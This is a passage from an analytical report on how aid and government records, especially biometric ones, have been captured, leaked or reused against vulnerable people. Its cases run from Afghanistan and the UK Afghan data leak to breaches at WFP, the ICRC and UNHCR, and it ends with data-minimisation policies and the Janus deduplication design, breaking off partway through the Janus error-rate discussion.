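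The adviser's account is second-hand, but it comes from several people who would have noticed if the system had stopped working. For APPS and AABIS, Rimmer's review relies on the 2021 MIT Technology Review article and does not mention the adviser's account. Its statement that all the old government's biometric data is believed to have passed to the Taliban is therefore less certain than it sounds. Even if the US removed the servers, ministries may have kept exported spreadsheets, backups or paper files.

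Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the Taliban had access to AABIS. This gap matters most because APPS would let them look up a name, while AABIS would let them identify a person who gave a false one. Human Rights Watch described AABIS as integrated into APPS in early 2021, but SIGAR's audit, which used data up to February of that year, found no electronic connection between the two. Anyone who captured only APPS may have found identification numbers instead of fingerprints.

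A person familiar with one of the six systems told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban had detained two senior employees of the company that maintained it, to force the company to continue its support. The company refused. This suggests that the Taliban had the system but could not run it properly without help.

### Lists, files and photographs

The best evidence that the Taliban used records involves ordinary employment files. In November 2021, Human Rights Watch published an investigation covering four provinces and based on 67 interviews. It documented the killing or enforced disappearance of 47 former members of the security forces between 15 August and 31 October. It also found that the Taliban had used employment records left by the former government to identify people for arrest and execution, as Rimmer also notes.

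A former military commander who was still in Afghanistan also said he had seen Taliban fighters at checkpoints comparing people's names and faces with lists of former soldiers and police. Because the lists included photographs, they probably came from personnel files rather than from neighbours, but he did not know which system. The Taliban also took over the offices of the former intelligence service, where payroll servers held the same kinds of data on its staff. Human Rights Watch could not verify that the Taliban had opened that payroll, though an official quoted in New Scientist said they had "everything".

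None of this required fingerprints, so an aid agency that deleted biometrics but kept names, photographs and addresses would leave much of the danger in place.

### Where the claim about captured scanners comes from

The claim that the Taliban used captured American devices to track people down comes from several sources of varying strength, though many articles state it as fact.

In the oldest reports, from 2016 and 2017, Taliban fighters stopped buses, scanned passengers' fingerprints and killed those they identified as members of the security forces. Rimmer cites a report by the Afghan broadcaster Tolo News on a hijacking in 2016. These incidents happened years before the takeover, so the Taliban could not have used the devices they captured in 2021. A scanner can identify people only by comparing their prints with stored ones, so if the reports are right, the attackers had a device with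 data on it or help from someone with access to a database.

In August 2021 The Intercept reported that the Taliban had seized HIIDE devices. Its sources, an official from the US Joint Special Operations Command and three former military personnel, feared what the Taliban could learn from the devices. One former special operations soldier thought the Taliban lacked the equipment to use the data but that Pakistan's intelligence service might help. The article is good evidence that the Taliban had the devices, but it gives no evidence that they had used them.

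On 21 August a Taliban brigade commander, Nawazuddin Haqqani, reportedly told Zenger News that his unit was using US-made handheld scanners to tap into the Interior Ministry's database and other national systems, and was collecting data on journalists and human rights workers, among others. He may have been telling the truth, but he had an interest in frightening people, and the claim would do that even if the scanners did not work. *The Taliban are showing us the dangers of personal data*, an opinion article (Schoemaker, 2021), is careful to say that the Taliban had "openly talked" about using the technology.

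The former commander who had seen the checkpoints told Human Rights Watch that Taliban fighters stormed his house in early November 2021 and held him for 12 days. He said they took his fingerprints and scanned his irises with a device he recognised as a HIIDE from his military training, and threatened to kill him if the scan confirmed that he had been in the military. The scan found no match, and they eventually let him go.

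His account shows that the Taliban had a working device, intended to use it and had a deadly motive. It also suggests that they could not search a complete database, because AABIS was supposed to contain the prints of people like him. He survived because the data was incomplete. The device may have searched only the profiles stored on it, or his own record may have been missing.

Human Rights Watch wrote that the Taliban "may have already used the data in some cases", but Input's headline about the findings presented Taliban use of leftover biometric data as established. None of these accounts identifies anyone the Taliban caught after August 2021 through a match on a captured device.

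### What the judges believed

Human Rights Watch also interviewed six Afghan judges, three of whom were in hiding in the country. They said the Supreme Court's payroll system held their fingerprints, iris scans, home addresses, family details, and the colour and number plates of their cars. All six thought the Taliban were using it to find judges.

One of the judges, known for her work against domestic violence, said that Taliban fighters came to her home on the first night they controlled her city. She had already left, and they then went to her mother's house, whose address she believed was recorded only in the Supreme Court system. Her account is specific, but its timing leaves the source of the address uncertain. The judges thought the servers were in Kabul, and the Taliban captured many provincial cities before they reached the capital. If she lived in one of those cities, the fighters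 would not yet have had the servers, and a local court file or an informer would be a more likely source. If she lived in Kabul, they would have had to get into the system within hours.

The judges also passed on a message from a Telegram group about a judge in Bamiyan, whom the Taliban arrested when he tried to renew his passport. Members of the group said his fingerprints had helped reveal his profession. If true, this is the clearest example of a biometric search exposing someone who had not said who he was. According to the article Rimmer cites, the Interior Ministry used AABIS to check passport applicants before 2021, so the account is plausible. But it reached Human Rights Watch third-hand, and the passport office could have learned his occupation from his application or from someone who knew him.

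The evidence of harm is thus strongest for plain employment records, weaker for biometrics and weakest for captured scanners. Causation also depends on whether the person would otherwise have escaped harm, a question the British government studied in detail after a British data breach.

### The leaked British list

In February 2022 an official at the UK Ministry of Defence emailed a spreadsheet to a trusted contact outside government. The official thought it listed about 150 Afghans who had applied to move to the UK because they had worked with British forces. The file also contained hidden data on more than 18,500 other applications, according to *The UK Afghan data breach report* (2026), a guide by AfghanEvac, a group that supports Afghan allies. The ministry learned of the leak in August 2023, when someone posted part of the data on Facebook. It then obtained a court order that banned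 anyone from reporting the leak or the order itself, and secretly began to relocate people it judged to be at highest risk.

The UK had turned down more than 15,700 of the roughly 18,800 main applicants on the list. An aid agency that keeps the files of people it has rejected likewise exposes them to the risk of a leak, even though they never received its help.

In early 2025 the ministry asked Paul Rimmer, a retired civil servant and former deputy chief of Defence Intelligence, to reassess the danger, and he examined how much the spreadsheet added to it. His review describes killings, torture and house searches in Afghanistan, and notes that the Afghan human rights group Rawadari documented 91 killings of former government employees and their relatives in 2024, up from 83 in 2023.

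Rimmer concluded that the spreadsheet probably added little. The Taliban already had the old government's records, and in close-knit communities people usually knew who had worked for foreign forces. By 2025 the Taliban seemed to care more about current threats than past opponents. Rimmer found no clear evidence that they had the spreadsheet, and some of its entries barely identified anyone. He called it "a piece of a puzzle" and thought it highly unlikely to be what prompted the Taliban to act.

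The High Court lifted the secrecy order in July 2025 because of this reasoning, according to its judgment (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2025). The government closed the secret relocation scheme. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a government witness said the review had "established a different risk appetite for us".

### How far Rimmer's argument goes

Rimmer's argument is a serious version of the objection that a persecutor may already have the information. It doesn't depend on APPS, because the Taliban also had bank, hospital and pension records. They held a great deal of data for almost four years without, as far as he could find, running a systematic campaign against everyone in it, which also fits his argument.

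But the old payrolls covered people the Afghan state had employed, so someone who drove a truck or repaired vehicles for the British might not appear in any of them. In the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), an MP asked Rimmer about such groups. He replied that the Taliban had a lot of information on people who had supported foreign forces, but that his terms of reference did not include a detailed analysis by group. For a family who had moved away and hidden their past, the spreadsheet might be the only record that linked them to the UK.

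Many people can also be at risk even when the average risk is low. Suppose, for illustration, that the Taliban could already identify 90% of the 18,800 main applicants without the spreadsheet. The leak would then expose the other 1,880, and their relatives, for the first time. Many of the people affected had already reached the UK by May 2025, but an official could still truthfully tell each applicant that the leak was unlikely to matter while knowing that it would matter to hundreds or thousands of them. Rimmer deliberately put no percentage on "unlikely". The committee's chair asked whether he meant a remaining risk of 25% to 35%, a range the chair said the Court of Appeal had noted, but Rimmer did not adopt it.

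Rimmer's evidence was also limited. Because he worked under the secrecy order, he could not speak freely with people unaware of the leak. Much of what he heard was anecdotal, and he told the committee it was impossible to say whether his interviewees were representative. Human rights groups could rarely explain why a particular person had been killed. One witness, whom the committee calls Person A, told him that the Taliban were deliberately killing people in revenge and had a unit called Yarmouk 60 to hunt Afghan special forces who had worked with the UK. Rimmer asked for corroboration and found none, but he told ministers about her account as a possible sign that he was wrong.

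Rimmer's reasoning would also be dangerous as a general rule, because any organisation that lost data could cite earlier leaks to argue that its own did less harm. He was addressing only what a government should do after one particular leak, so an agency deciding whether to collect data cannot rely on his answer.

### The evidence against the review

After the court lifted the order, the charity Refugee Legal Support and researchers at Lancaster University and the University of York surveyed 350 Afghans. Of these, 231 said the ministry had told them their data was in the leak. According to Lancaster University's *Ministry of Defence Afghan data leak*, 200 of the 231 reported risks to themselves or threats to their families. Arab News' *Dozens of Afghans say colleagues, relatives killed after UK data breach* adds that more than 40% had received death threats and that 49 said relatives or colleagues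 had been killed because of the leak.

These figures reflect what respondents believe. Two people may have reported the same death, and people who had lost someone may have been more likely to take part. Respondents learned of the leak only in July 2025 and may then have attributed earlier attacks to it. Few could have known which source the Taliban had used. In Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2026), a former interpreter says that his brother was killed and his wife shot, and connects a later Taliban search to the leak. But the search could also have resulted from his work as an interpreter, which local people may have known about.

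The survey still matters because it reached people Rimmer could not question openly. Professor Sara de Jong, one of the researchers, told Forces News that affected Afghans had no central place to report threats. Without one, the government had no systematic way to learn whether Rimmer's assessment was wrong.

The House of Commons Defence Committee published *Shifting heaven and earth?* in July 2026. AfghanEvac's guide says the committee found Rimmer's review coherent, independent and a fair reflection of the evidence he received. But the committee had heard a wider range of evidence that the Taliban were still targeting Afghans linked to the UK, or were doing so more often. It concluded that the review should not be the final word on risk, and did not settle whether the Taliban had used the list. It asked the government to reassess the danger regularly.

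A better comparison may be possible using the UK scheme, which accepted applications from April 2021 to July 2025. The spreadsheet left the ministry in February 2022, so it cannot include people who applied later. Researchers could compare arrests, threats and deaths among people who applied in the months before and after that date. If the two groups had similar jobs and lived in similar places, a clear gap would suggest that the list itself had caused harm. The comparison would be imperfect, since those who applied first may have been in the most danger, and it would miss anyone the Taliban found through a relative's entry.

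The British cases also show that people can be harmed when officials lack records. The ministry said it had sent the spreadsheet outside government partly because it had lost access to Afghan employment records and needed another way to check who was eligible. It also wrongly refused many former members of two Afghan units that had worked closely with British special forces, because the officials deciding their cases had not seen the UK's own payment records. By March 2026 a review had overturned 884 of those refusals. Britain held the payment records that helped these men prove their service, so the Taliban could not inherit them.

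## Theft, compulsion and reuse of aid records

An agency can lose control of its records even without a government collapse or an emailing mistake. Theft is taking or copying records without the holder's permission. Compulsion is using power over an agency, such as the ability to stop its food deliveries, to make it hand over records or give up control of them. Reuse is using a record for a purpose other than the one the agency collected it for, and it can happen without a change of holder.

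### The breach of WFP's application in Gaza

On 14 May 2026 intruders got into WFP's Self-Registration Application for Palestine, an online form through which people in Gaza sign up for food and cash. WFP told the news outlet The New Humanitarian that the breach had exposed information on about 600,000 households. Antoniuk reports in *UN food agency investigates breach exposing data of Gaza aid recipients* that the information included names, identification numbers, phone numbers and location details such as the neighbourhood.

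WFP built the application because registering in Gaza used to mean long queues and expensive journeys. On a project page updated a month before the breach, WFP (2026) reported that more than two million people there had registered remotely. The cost had fallen from $12 to $0.50 per household, and the agency had spent the $9.4 million it saved on food and other essentials. Remote registration also spared people a trip through a war zone. The saving was about $4.70 per person, but it came from replacing in-person registration, so a shorter online form would probably have saved nearly as much.

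*Surveilled, targeted, and now hacked*, a statement that the digital rights group Access Now issued with other organisations and academics, lists what applicants had to enter in the form and keep up to date. Besides the four kinds of data that WFP has said were exposed, the list includes dates of birth, marital status, relatives' names and ID numbers, pregnancies, disabilities, the number of times the family had moved since October 2023 and the date of its latest move. WFP has not said whether the intruders also took these details.

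Neither list includes fingerprints, irises or face scans, so an agency that collected no biometrics could still lose a file like this one, which links a name to a working phone number and a neighbourhood.

#### What WFP did, and what its critics say it did not do

WFP told recipients about the breach in a Telegram message on 31 May, 17 days after it happened. On 2 June it said it had temporarily disabled the application to strengthen its security. A spokesperson said WFP had taken "immediate action" to shut down the platform and contain the intrusion, so the date of the shutdown is unclear. Skau (2026), in *Opening remarks by the Acting Executive Director*, told WFP's governing board that month that the attack was "being managed as well as it can be" and was one reason for his recent trip to Jerusalem.

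The most serious criticism is that WFP may have had a warning before the breach that it could have acted on. Access Now cites reporting by The New Humanitarian that an independent expert warned WFP about weaknesses in the system two days beforehand. Staff reportedly passed the warning to headquarters and were told that the problem was solved. The intruders got in on the day staff reported it, and nobody noticed for another day or two. 7amleh's *The World Food Programme Must Ensure the Protection of the Palestinian Data* (2026), a statement by a Palestinian digital rights group, says instead that WFP's own staff had flagged the weakness.

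7amleh also compares the 17 days with a 72-hour benchmark for reporting breaches. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the 72-hour limit in EU law applies to telling a regulator, and WFP answers to no such regulator. EU law requires organisations to tell the people affected "without undue delay" when the risk to them is high. WFP may have needed a day or two to discover the breach, but it then took about two weeks to send a message it could have written without knowing who the intruders were. An earlier warning would have helped people most against fraud, since they could have distrusted callers who knew their ID numbers. It would have helped less against anyone trying to find them, because a family cannot change its ID numbers and may have nowhere else to go.

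WFP said it was unaware of any "misuse or exploitation" of the data, but this is weak evidence that none occurred. Access Now, again citing The New Humanitarian, says WFP had not carried out a risk assessment by 31 May, and someone who receives a threatening call or whose house is searched by soldiers has no way of knowing where the information came from.

#### Who would gain from the file

Access Now fears that the exposed records could help the Israeli military choose targets. It says the military uses AI systems that run on mass surveillance data about Gaza's population, and that the records are exactly the kind of information that feeds these systems. This is a reason for alarm about what a new holder could do with the records, but there is no public evidence that Israel has them.

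Israel also already has some of the breached data. It controls the Palestinian population registry, so it would learn little from names and ID numbers, just as Rimmer thought the Taliban would learn little from the British spreadsheet. But the registry cannot show the current neighbourhood of a family that has fled several times, which the family had to keep up to date for WFP. The phone number is also valuable because it may link a person to other data. How much the breach added therefore depends on what "location data" means, which 7amleh has asked WFP to explain. A neighbourhood of thousands of people reveals much less than a shelter number or coordinates.

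Others who might obtain the file have fewer sources of their own. A criminal could use it to pose as WFP and ask families for a fee to keep their ration. WFP's project page already listed cloned registration pages among the problems with its web platform. An armed group in Gaza could use the file to look for relatives of someone it suspects of collaboration.

WFP has not publicly identified the intruders or said how they got in, and Antoniuk reports that it was not clear whether any of the data had leaked. WFP has counted only households. If the 600,000 households averaged three or four people, they would include between 1.8 and 2.4 million people, roughly everyone who had registered. The only harm shown so far is the exposure itself, though it is reasonable to fear more. The application's security failed, and legal immunity could not stop a thief because it binds only governments and courts.

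Access Now wants WFP to keep the application switched off until it has completed a risk assessment specific to Gaza, and wants donors to ask for an independent security audit. Registering 600,000 households in person instead would cost about $6.9 million more, by WFP's figures, and people would have to travel and queue again. Access Now says its conditions must not delay aid. WFP could avoid a delay by continuing to use its existing lists and registering only people who are missing from them.

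### The Red Cross, and a second UN agency

7amleh argues that WFP had good reason to expect an attack, because in 2022 hackers had exposed data that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held on more than 515,000 people. The ICRC and national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies used these records to trace people separated from their families by war, disaster or migration, including missing people, detainees and children travelling alone.

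SecurityWeek reported that Robert Mardini, then the ICRC's director-general, publicly asked the attackers to "do the right thing" and not share, sell or leak the data. Once data has been copied, its holder has few other options. The ICRC also had to shut down the systems behind its tracing programme, so the theft immediately harmed families by interrupting their searches. When the organisation released its findings the following month, it had no evidence that anyone had published or traded the records.

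The ICRC announced the attack the day after confirming it. Within a month, it explained that the intruders had used a flaw it had not yet patched and had been inside its systems for about 70 days. These disclosures allowed people to judge their own risk and other agencies to check for the same flaw.

Collecting less data would have helped the ICRC only partly, because a tracing service can't help a mother find her son unless it stores both of their names and some way of reaching them. It is much less clear why WFP needed to know how many times a family had moved since 2023.

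On 4 December 2026 UNHCR disclosed a data theft. Greig (2026), in *UN Refugee Agency says 660,000 impacted by data breach*, reports that attackers used a vulnerability in the agency's Integrated Refugee Health Information System to reach data on 660,000 people in at least 11 countries, including Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Kenya. The data included names, email addresses and employment details, as well as health information for 140,000 of the people affected.

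According to UNHCR's *2025 Public Health Global Review* (2026), 21 countries use the system. In 2025, UNHCR's health programmes supported 20,861 refugees on HIV treatment and provided more than a million mental health consultations. People may hide HIV treatment or mental health care from their own families, and a neighbour with the file could harm them even if no government had any interest in doing so. Greig does not report which diagnoses the attackers reached, so nobody outside UNHCR can tell how many people face this danger.

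| | ICRC, 2022 | WFP, May 2026 | UNHCR, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | More than 515,000 | About 600,000 households | 660,000 |
| Most sensitive data | Missing people, detainees, children alone | Location and ID numbers | Health details of 140,000 people |
| First public notice | One day after confirming the attack | 17 days after the breach | Date of the breach not disclosed |
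| How the attackers got in | An unpatched flaw, which the ICRC identified | Not disclosed | A vulnerability, with no details |
| Who they were | Unknown | Not disclosed | Unknown |

Three of the world's largest humanitarian organisations lost records in the five years from 2022 to 2026. For these three alone, that is three losses in 15 organisation-years, or 20% a year. This is far too high as an estimate for a single database, because it leaves out organisations with no known breach and each of the three runs many systems. Even so, the 2% yearly risk used earlier as an illustration does not seem alarmist. Agencies also report possible breaches that may turn out not to have happened. In April, the Norwegian Refugee Council (2026) reported a potential security issue but had no confirmation at the time that it had affected any data.

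### Yemen: a dispute over who would hold the data

In Yemen, WFP and the Houthi authorities disputed control of the aid records before most of them existed. In December 2018, WFP said it had found people diverting food meant for hungry families in Sana'a, the Houthi-controlled capital. It asked the Houthi authorities to let it choose the recipients itself and register them biometrically.

Houthi officials refused to let WFP control the data, which they said would break Yemeni law, and they suspected that it could end up with foreign intelligence services. They also had an interest in keeping the old lists, because whoever writes a food list can reward supporters. But their suspicion was not absurd, since a coalition led by Saudi Arabia was bombing Houthi territory, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were among the largest donors to the aid effort. WFP also had reason to fear Houthi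 control of the data, because the Houthis could have used a biometric register of the population to find recruits or opponents, or to cut off a critic's family.

In June 2019 WFP suspended food distributions to about 850,000 people in Sana'a, but continued to feed malnourished children and pregnant and breastfeeding women. It resumed distributions in August, after signing an agreement with the Houthi authorities on registration and the selection of recipients. The agreement was difficult to carry out. In December 2023 WFP paused general food distributions across the Houthi-controlled north because it was short of money and had not agreed with the authorities on how to limit food to those who needed it most.

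The suspension caused the clearest harm in this case. WFP did not give up control, and hundreds of thousands of people missed food for about two months because of a dispute over their data in which they had no say. The data itself did no harm, since no holder used a record against anyone and neither side's fears about how the other would use a register came true. WFP could perhaps have demanded an independent check on who was receiving food without also asking the Houthis to accept a biometric database run by outsiders. The changes in Ethiopia suggest that the check alone would have addressed much of the diversion.

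Immunity gives an agency legal grounds to refuse such demands but cannot keep armed men out of its offices. On 31 August 2025 Houthi forces entered WFP's premises in Sana'a, seized UN property and detained UN staff. If any of the seized equipment held recipients' records, their protection then depended on encryption and on the detained staff not helping their captors gain access.

### Israel's demand for aid workers' details

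Since 2025, according to 7amleh, Israeli government Resolution No. 2542 has required humanitarian organisations to hand over personal data on people connected to their work in Gaza as a condition of operating there. Israel says it needs to keep members of armed groups out of aid organisations. Médecins Sans Frontières and Oxfam refused, arguing that giving the data to a party to the conflict would endanger lives. Organisations have challenged the requirement in court.

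Israel's stated purpose is legitimate, and an organisation that employed a fighter would endanger its other staff and its patients. But a complete staff list contains far more than screening requires. It would show Israel where each nurse and driver works, and perhaps who their relatives are, in a war that has killed many aid workers. To reduce the danger, an organisation could ask a neutral body to compare its list with Israel's and report only the matches. Both sides would have to trust that body, and the organisation would still need a fair way to dispute a match.

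No public evidence links a killing to a list that an organisation handed over. The organisations that refused to hand over lists protected their staff's data, but they risked losing permission to work, which would also harm the patients and families they serve. UN agencies can invoke their immunity against such demands, while private charities depend on the courts and on how many of them refuse together. 7amleh has asked the whole UN system to promise never to give recipients' or aid workers' data to a party to the conflict in return for access. WFP's breach complicates such a promise, because the exposed file contains the same categories of data that the charities had refused to hand over.

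### Kenyans whose fingerprints were in refugee registers

The clearest proven harm from reuse is in Kenya. From the early 1990s, drought and poverty led some Kenyan citizens in the north-east, many of them ethnic Somalis, to register as refugees in the Dadaab camps to get food and medical care. Some were children whose parents registered the whole family. When these citizens later applied for the national identity card that Kenyans need from the age of 18, officials matched their fingerprints to refugee records and turned them down. Campaigners have estimated that this affected at least 40,000 people.

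A Kenyan without an identity card cannot vote or open a bank account, and struggles to get a formal job or pass a police checkpoint. The same problem later arose in Bangladesh, where a passport office delayed a young man's application because his father had once registered the family for relief.

The state has a reason to check, because a refugee may falsely claim citizenship. As in Bangladesh, the fingerprint matches were mostly correct, and the refugee records were wrong only about nationality. If the records had been used only for aid, that error would not have harmed these people. Biometrics made the error harder to escape, because someone with only a ration card could have thrown the card away.

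Kenyan families gave their fingerprints to get food, and years later the state treated the prints as evidence against their citizenship, which was a failure of purpose limitation. Matches stopped many applications for identity cards, when officials could reasonably have asked for a birth certificate or a statement from a village elder instead. Kenya has since cleared thousands of people through vetting exercises, but some of them had spent years without a card.

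### Lebanon, Iraq and the registers of host states

For years, Lebanon asked UNHCR for its data on Syrian refugees. In August 2023, UNHCR agreed to share basic biographical details with General Security, the Lebanese agency in charge of immigration. Lebanon promised not to use the data in ways that violated international law and reaffirmed its commitment not to return people to danger. This kind of sharing is consistent with what UNHCR tells refugees when it registers them.

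Lebanese officials then complained that the data did not include people's dates of entry into the country. Under a 2019 decision, General Security could deport Syrians who had entered irregularly after 24 April of that year. Names and dates of birth would help officials issue residence permits, but adding dates of entry would also help them identify people they could deport.

Human Rights Watch documented the Lebanese army deporting Syrians from April 2023, including some registered with UNHCR. These deportations began before the agreement, so the shared data cannot have caused them, and soldiers found people through raids and at checkpoints, which require no list. The data could still have made later deportations easier. UNHCR withheld the dates, which were the detail that could most obviously be used against refugees, but the rest of the protection relied on Lebanon's promise. Bashar al-Assad's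 government, which many of these refugees feared, fell in December 2024, but the register in Lebanon remained and Syrians were still under pressure to leave.

Some governments take over all refugee registration from UNHCR. Turkey did so in September 2018, and Iraq is among the states that have been doing so. This can benefit refugees, because a state can grant legal residence and UNHCR cannot, and because UNHCR's shrinking budget makes its own registration less reliable. A handover becomes reuse if a ministry searches the data people gave to get protection and uses it to arrest or expel them.

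Human Rights Watch reported in 2024 that Iraqi authorities had detained and deported Syrians, including people with valid residence papers or UNHCR registration. The cases show that an authority with a motive to remove refugees may also hold their addresses, but not that officials used a refugee register to find the people they deported. Before handing registration over to a government, UNHCR can still decide how much of its existing files to pass on. A ministry needs a name, a photograph and a date of birth to renew a permit, but not the refugee's account of why he fled or the names of relatives who stayed behind. UNHCR loses that choice once the ministry conducts the interviews itself.

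## Data minimisation in aid registration

Data minimisation protects people against thieves, hostile governments and later managers, because none of them can misuse data that an agency does not hold. But an agency that promises to minimise data may mean any of four things, and a system can do well on one and badly on the others.

### Four limits on a record

An agency can limit which fields it records, how long it keeps them, who can read them and which questions the system can answer.

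| What the agency limits | Weak limit | Strong limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | Staff record religion and relatives' addresses to hand out rice | Staff record household size and a card number |
| Time | The file stays after the family has left | Staff delete the file when the programme closes |
| Readers | Every office can open every record | Only staff of one programme can open its records |
| Questions | A fingerprint brings up a full profile | A fingerprint brings up only "registered" or "not registered" |

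In its biometrics policy, the ICRC (2019) tells staff to collect only what is strictly necessary, delete it as soon as they no longer need it and restrict access to people who need to know. An annex to the policy ranks designs by risk. Checking a person against one template is less risky than searching for them among many, and storing biometrics on a card the person keeps is less risky than storing them in a central database. The lowest-risk design is one in which the ICRC itself cannot see or extract the biometrics.

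Limiting the questions a system can answer matters most when its records change hands. Whoever takes over a spreadsheet can sort it by ethnicity or list every widow in a village, even if the agency never did. If a system can only show whether the person at the scanner has registered before, neither a new holder nor the agency's own director can get a list of names out of it.

Minimisation is different from encryption, which makes data unreadable to anyone without the key. If an encrypted payroll has forty fields per soldier, a new government that obtains the key can read all forty. A captor would learn very little from a handwritten list of ration numbers, even though it is unencrypted. Encryption can also enforce minimisation if the agency arranges the keys so that nobody can read the data on their own.

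Anonymisation means changing data so that nobody can identify the people in it. Under the ICRC's definition, data is not anonymous if someone could reverse the process by decoding it or matching it with other data. An agency can publish an anonymous count of children by district, but it can't run registration on anonymous data, because registration has to recognise the same person again. Replacing names with code numbers is only pseudonymisation, since whoever has the key to the codes can put the names back.

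Some aid organisations compare lists by exchanging hashes, which are codes computed from details such as a name and date of birth. *xDup* (Rausch, Chatel and Lueks, 2026) points out that anyone who receives the hashes can hash the details of a person they are looking for and check whether the result is on the list. They can also hash every likely combination of name and birth date. Ten thousand common names and a century of birth dates make about 365 million combinations, which an ordinary computer can work through in minutes.

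Hashing does not work for biometrics. The ICRC (2021) explained on its blog that changing a single character in a password produces a completely different hash, so two scans of the same finger, which always differ slightly, would produce different hashes too.

### What Oxfam, the Red Cross and UNHCR decided

The development charity Oxfam suspended the use of biometrics in its own operations in 2015. Its *Responsible Program Data Policy* (2015) included a right not to be put at risk. In 2017 Oxfam commissioned a review from The Engine Room, a civil society consultancy. According to Biometric Update, the review found that organisations using biometrics had generally not measured the fraud they wanted to prevent, which made it practically impossible to judge whether the technology was proportionate. The Engine Room's *Biometrics in the Humanitarian Sector* (2023) still found limited evidence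 for the claimed benefits.

The moratorium was hard to maintain. Oxfam's head of information security, James Eaton-Lee, told a webinar that donors, and partners already using biometrics, were a central reason for the charity's interest in the technology. Biometric Update quotes him as saying that it is difficult to hold such a position "when you don't know what safe looks like". In May 2021 Oxfam replaced the ban with a policy that projects must either build in safeguards at the funding stage or not use biometrics. According to Biometric Update, Oxfam privacy analyst Elizabeth Shaughnessy said the charity had to plan for "at least a lifetime", because the data can outlast any contract. It makes sense to settle the safeguards at the funding stage, because an agency will find it harder to refuse fingerprinting after it has promised a donor biometric lists.

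The ICRC adopted a more specific rule in August 2019, after 18 months of work. *Reflecting on the International Committee of the Red Cross's Biometric Policy* (Hayes and Marelli, 2023) is an insider account of the reasoning, since Hayes advised the ICRC on the policy and Marelli runs its data protection office. The ICRC allows biometrics where a humanitarian task depends on them, such as using DNA to identify the dead. Aid distribution does not, because agencies have long managed it without biometrics and would use them mainly for efficiency. The ICRC decided that its interest in efficiency did not outweigh the risks to people's rights.

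ICRC staff may therefore put a template on a card that the recipient keeps, but the organisation may not build a database of templates. A recipient can withdraw by destroying the card. If a government demands the templates, the ICRC has none to hand over. The ICRC must also serve people who decline biometrics. Under that rule, the 400 families in Bangladesh would have kept receiving food.

The policy has limits. In an emergency, the ICRC may temporarily take over another organisation's biometric system so that people do not lose aid. It then has six months to assess the system and propose changes. The ICRC could therefore end up holding a database that it would have refused to build. The ban on biometric databases also could not protect the names and contact details in the tracing records that hackers reached in 2022.

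UNHCR made the opposite choice with its central store, which it describes as "ensuring a globally unique identity for every refugee". 

Hayes and Marelli acknowledge that UNHCR also has a clear mandate, which most aid organisations lack, to identify refugees and give them documents. A UNHCR official told SecureIDNews that when refugees move to another camp, staff can identify them and transfer their whole case, so care continues where it left off. In a statement for the Biometrics Institute's *20-year Anniversary Report*, UNHCR said it also wants refugees to be able to update their data remotely and carry a portable digital identity. It accepted a "huge responsibility" to keep assessing how it secures, uses and ultimately destroys biometric data.

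UNHCR's mandate is a good reason to be able to recognise a person in more than one country, but a weaker reason to keep everything else in the file. A global search needs a biometric template and a record of which office holds the case, but not the person's religion or the names of relatives at home. The ICRC can do without a central database more easily than UNHCR because its programmes are much smaller and usually confined to one region.

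### What cards cannot do

A biometric card lets staff confirm that the man collecting food is the man they enrolled, but not that he has enrolled only once, because finding duplicates requires a searchable database of biometric records. The ICRC accepted this limitation when it chose cards, and uses other checks to find people who register twice.

*Janus* describes the weaknesses of relying on identity papers or community leaders to check recipients. Many recipients have no identity papers. Community leaders can say who is eligible but are poor at remembering, over a long period, who has already registered. A leader's paper list can also expose everyone on it if someone seizes it, so an agency that gives up biometric databases may still hold a dangerous list.

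### Janus: a search that returns one bit

Janus is a design for finding double registrations without a readable biometric database. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, and CISPA, a German computer security centre, developed it with the ICRC, which helped to fund the work. They wanted a system that could:

- return a single bit, meaning a yes or no, to show whether a person had already registered
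- add newcomers one at a time, so that staff could catch a second attempt immediately
- keep wrongful refusals as rare as the agency chose
- reveal nothing about recipients to someone who broke into one part of the system
- prevent anyone who seized a registration station from using it without the agency
- protect the stored data for at least 20 to 30 years

A typical ICRC programme has 1,000 to 10,000 recipients, and a few have up to 100,000. The researchers designed the system mainly for about 10,000 recipients, so that it could run on ordinary computers with limited internet connections.

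Janus divides the work between two computers. One is at the registration station, for example in a local Red Cross branch. The other, called the biometric provider, is somewhere safer, such as the ICRC's headquarters in Geneva. A registration has five steps:

1. Staff at the station decide whether the person is eligible for aid.
2. They scan the person's fingers or irises.
3. The two computers jointly compare the scan with the stored templates, and the station receives a yes or no. The provider learns neither the scan nor the answer.
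4. If the answer is no, the computers add the new template to the protected store.
5. The station deletes the scan.

The researchers built three versions, each protecting the stored templates in a different way. They timed each version on a single processor core, using random data of the right size instead of real people's biometrics.

#### Secret sharing

The first version splits each template into two shares. If part of a template is 1011, the station draws a random string, say 0110, and flips each digit of the template where the random string has a 1, which gives 1101. It keeps 0110, sends 1101 to the provider and deletes the original. Either share alone could belong to any template, so no amount of computing power can recover the fingerprint from it. To compare a new scan, the computers use secure computation, which lets two parties calculate a result together without showing each other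 their inputs.

This version gives the strongest protection but is slow. With 1,000 people enrolled, checking two irises took 39 seconds and required the computers to exchange 0.93 gigabytes of data, while checking four fingerprints took 52 seconds and 2.36 gigabytes. Both time and data grow in proportion to enrolment, so with 10,000 people each iris check would take about six and a half minutes. The researchers recommend this version only for smaller programmes.

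#### Homomorphic encryption

In the second version, the station stores encrypted templates and only the provider has the key. Homomorphic encryption lets the station calculate how far a new scan is from each template without decrypting anything. The station then masks the results, and the two computers use secure computation to check whether any distance is small enough to count as a match. With 8,000 people enrolled, a check took 40 seconds and 56 megabytes of data for two irises, and 4.4 seconds and 155 megabytes for four fingerprints. The encryption should withstand future quantum computers. The researchers recommend this version for larger programmes.

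#### A secure enclave

The third version keeps the templates in an enclave, a sealed area of the station's processor that other software cannot read. The enclave answers a query only if the provider has signed it, and the provider signs without seeing the scan. A check against 8,000 people took less than 0.05 seconds. But the station needs special hardware, the agency must trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have extracted secrets from such enclaves. The Janus team therefore does not claim that this version would protect templates for decades.

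#### Error rates

The researchers calculated Janus's error rates from typical figures for ordinary biometric matching, since Janus makes nearly the same comparisons on protected data. They did not measure the rates directly. If one comparison has a 0.01% chance of a false match, a newcomer compared with 10,000 people has a 63% chance of falsely matching at least one of them, which would make the system useless.

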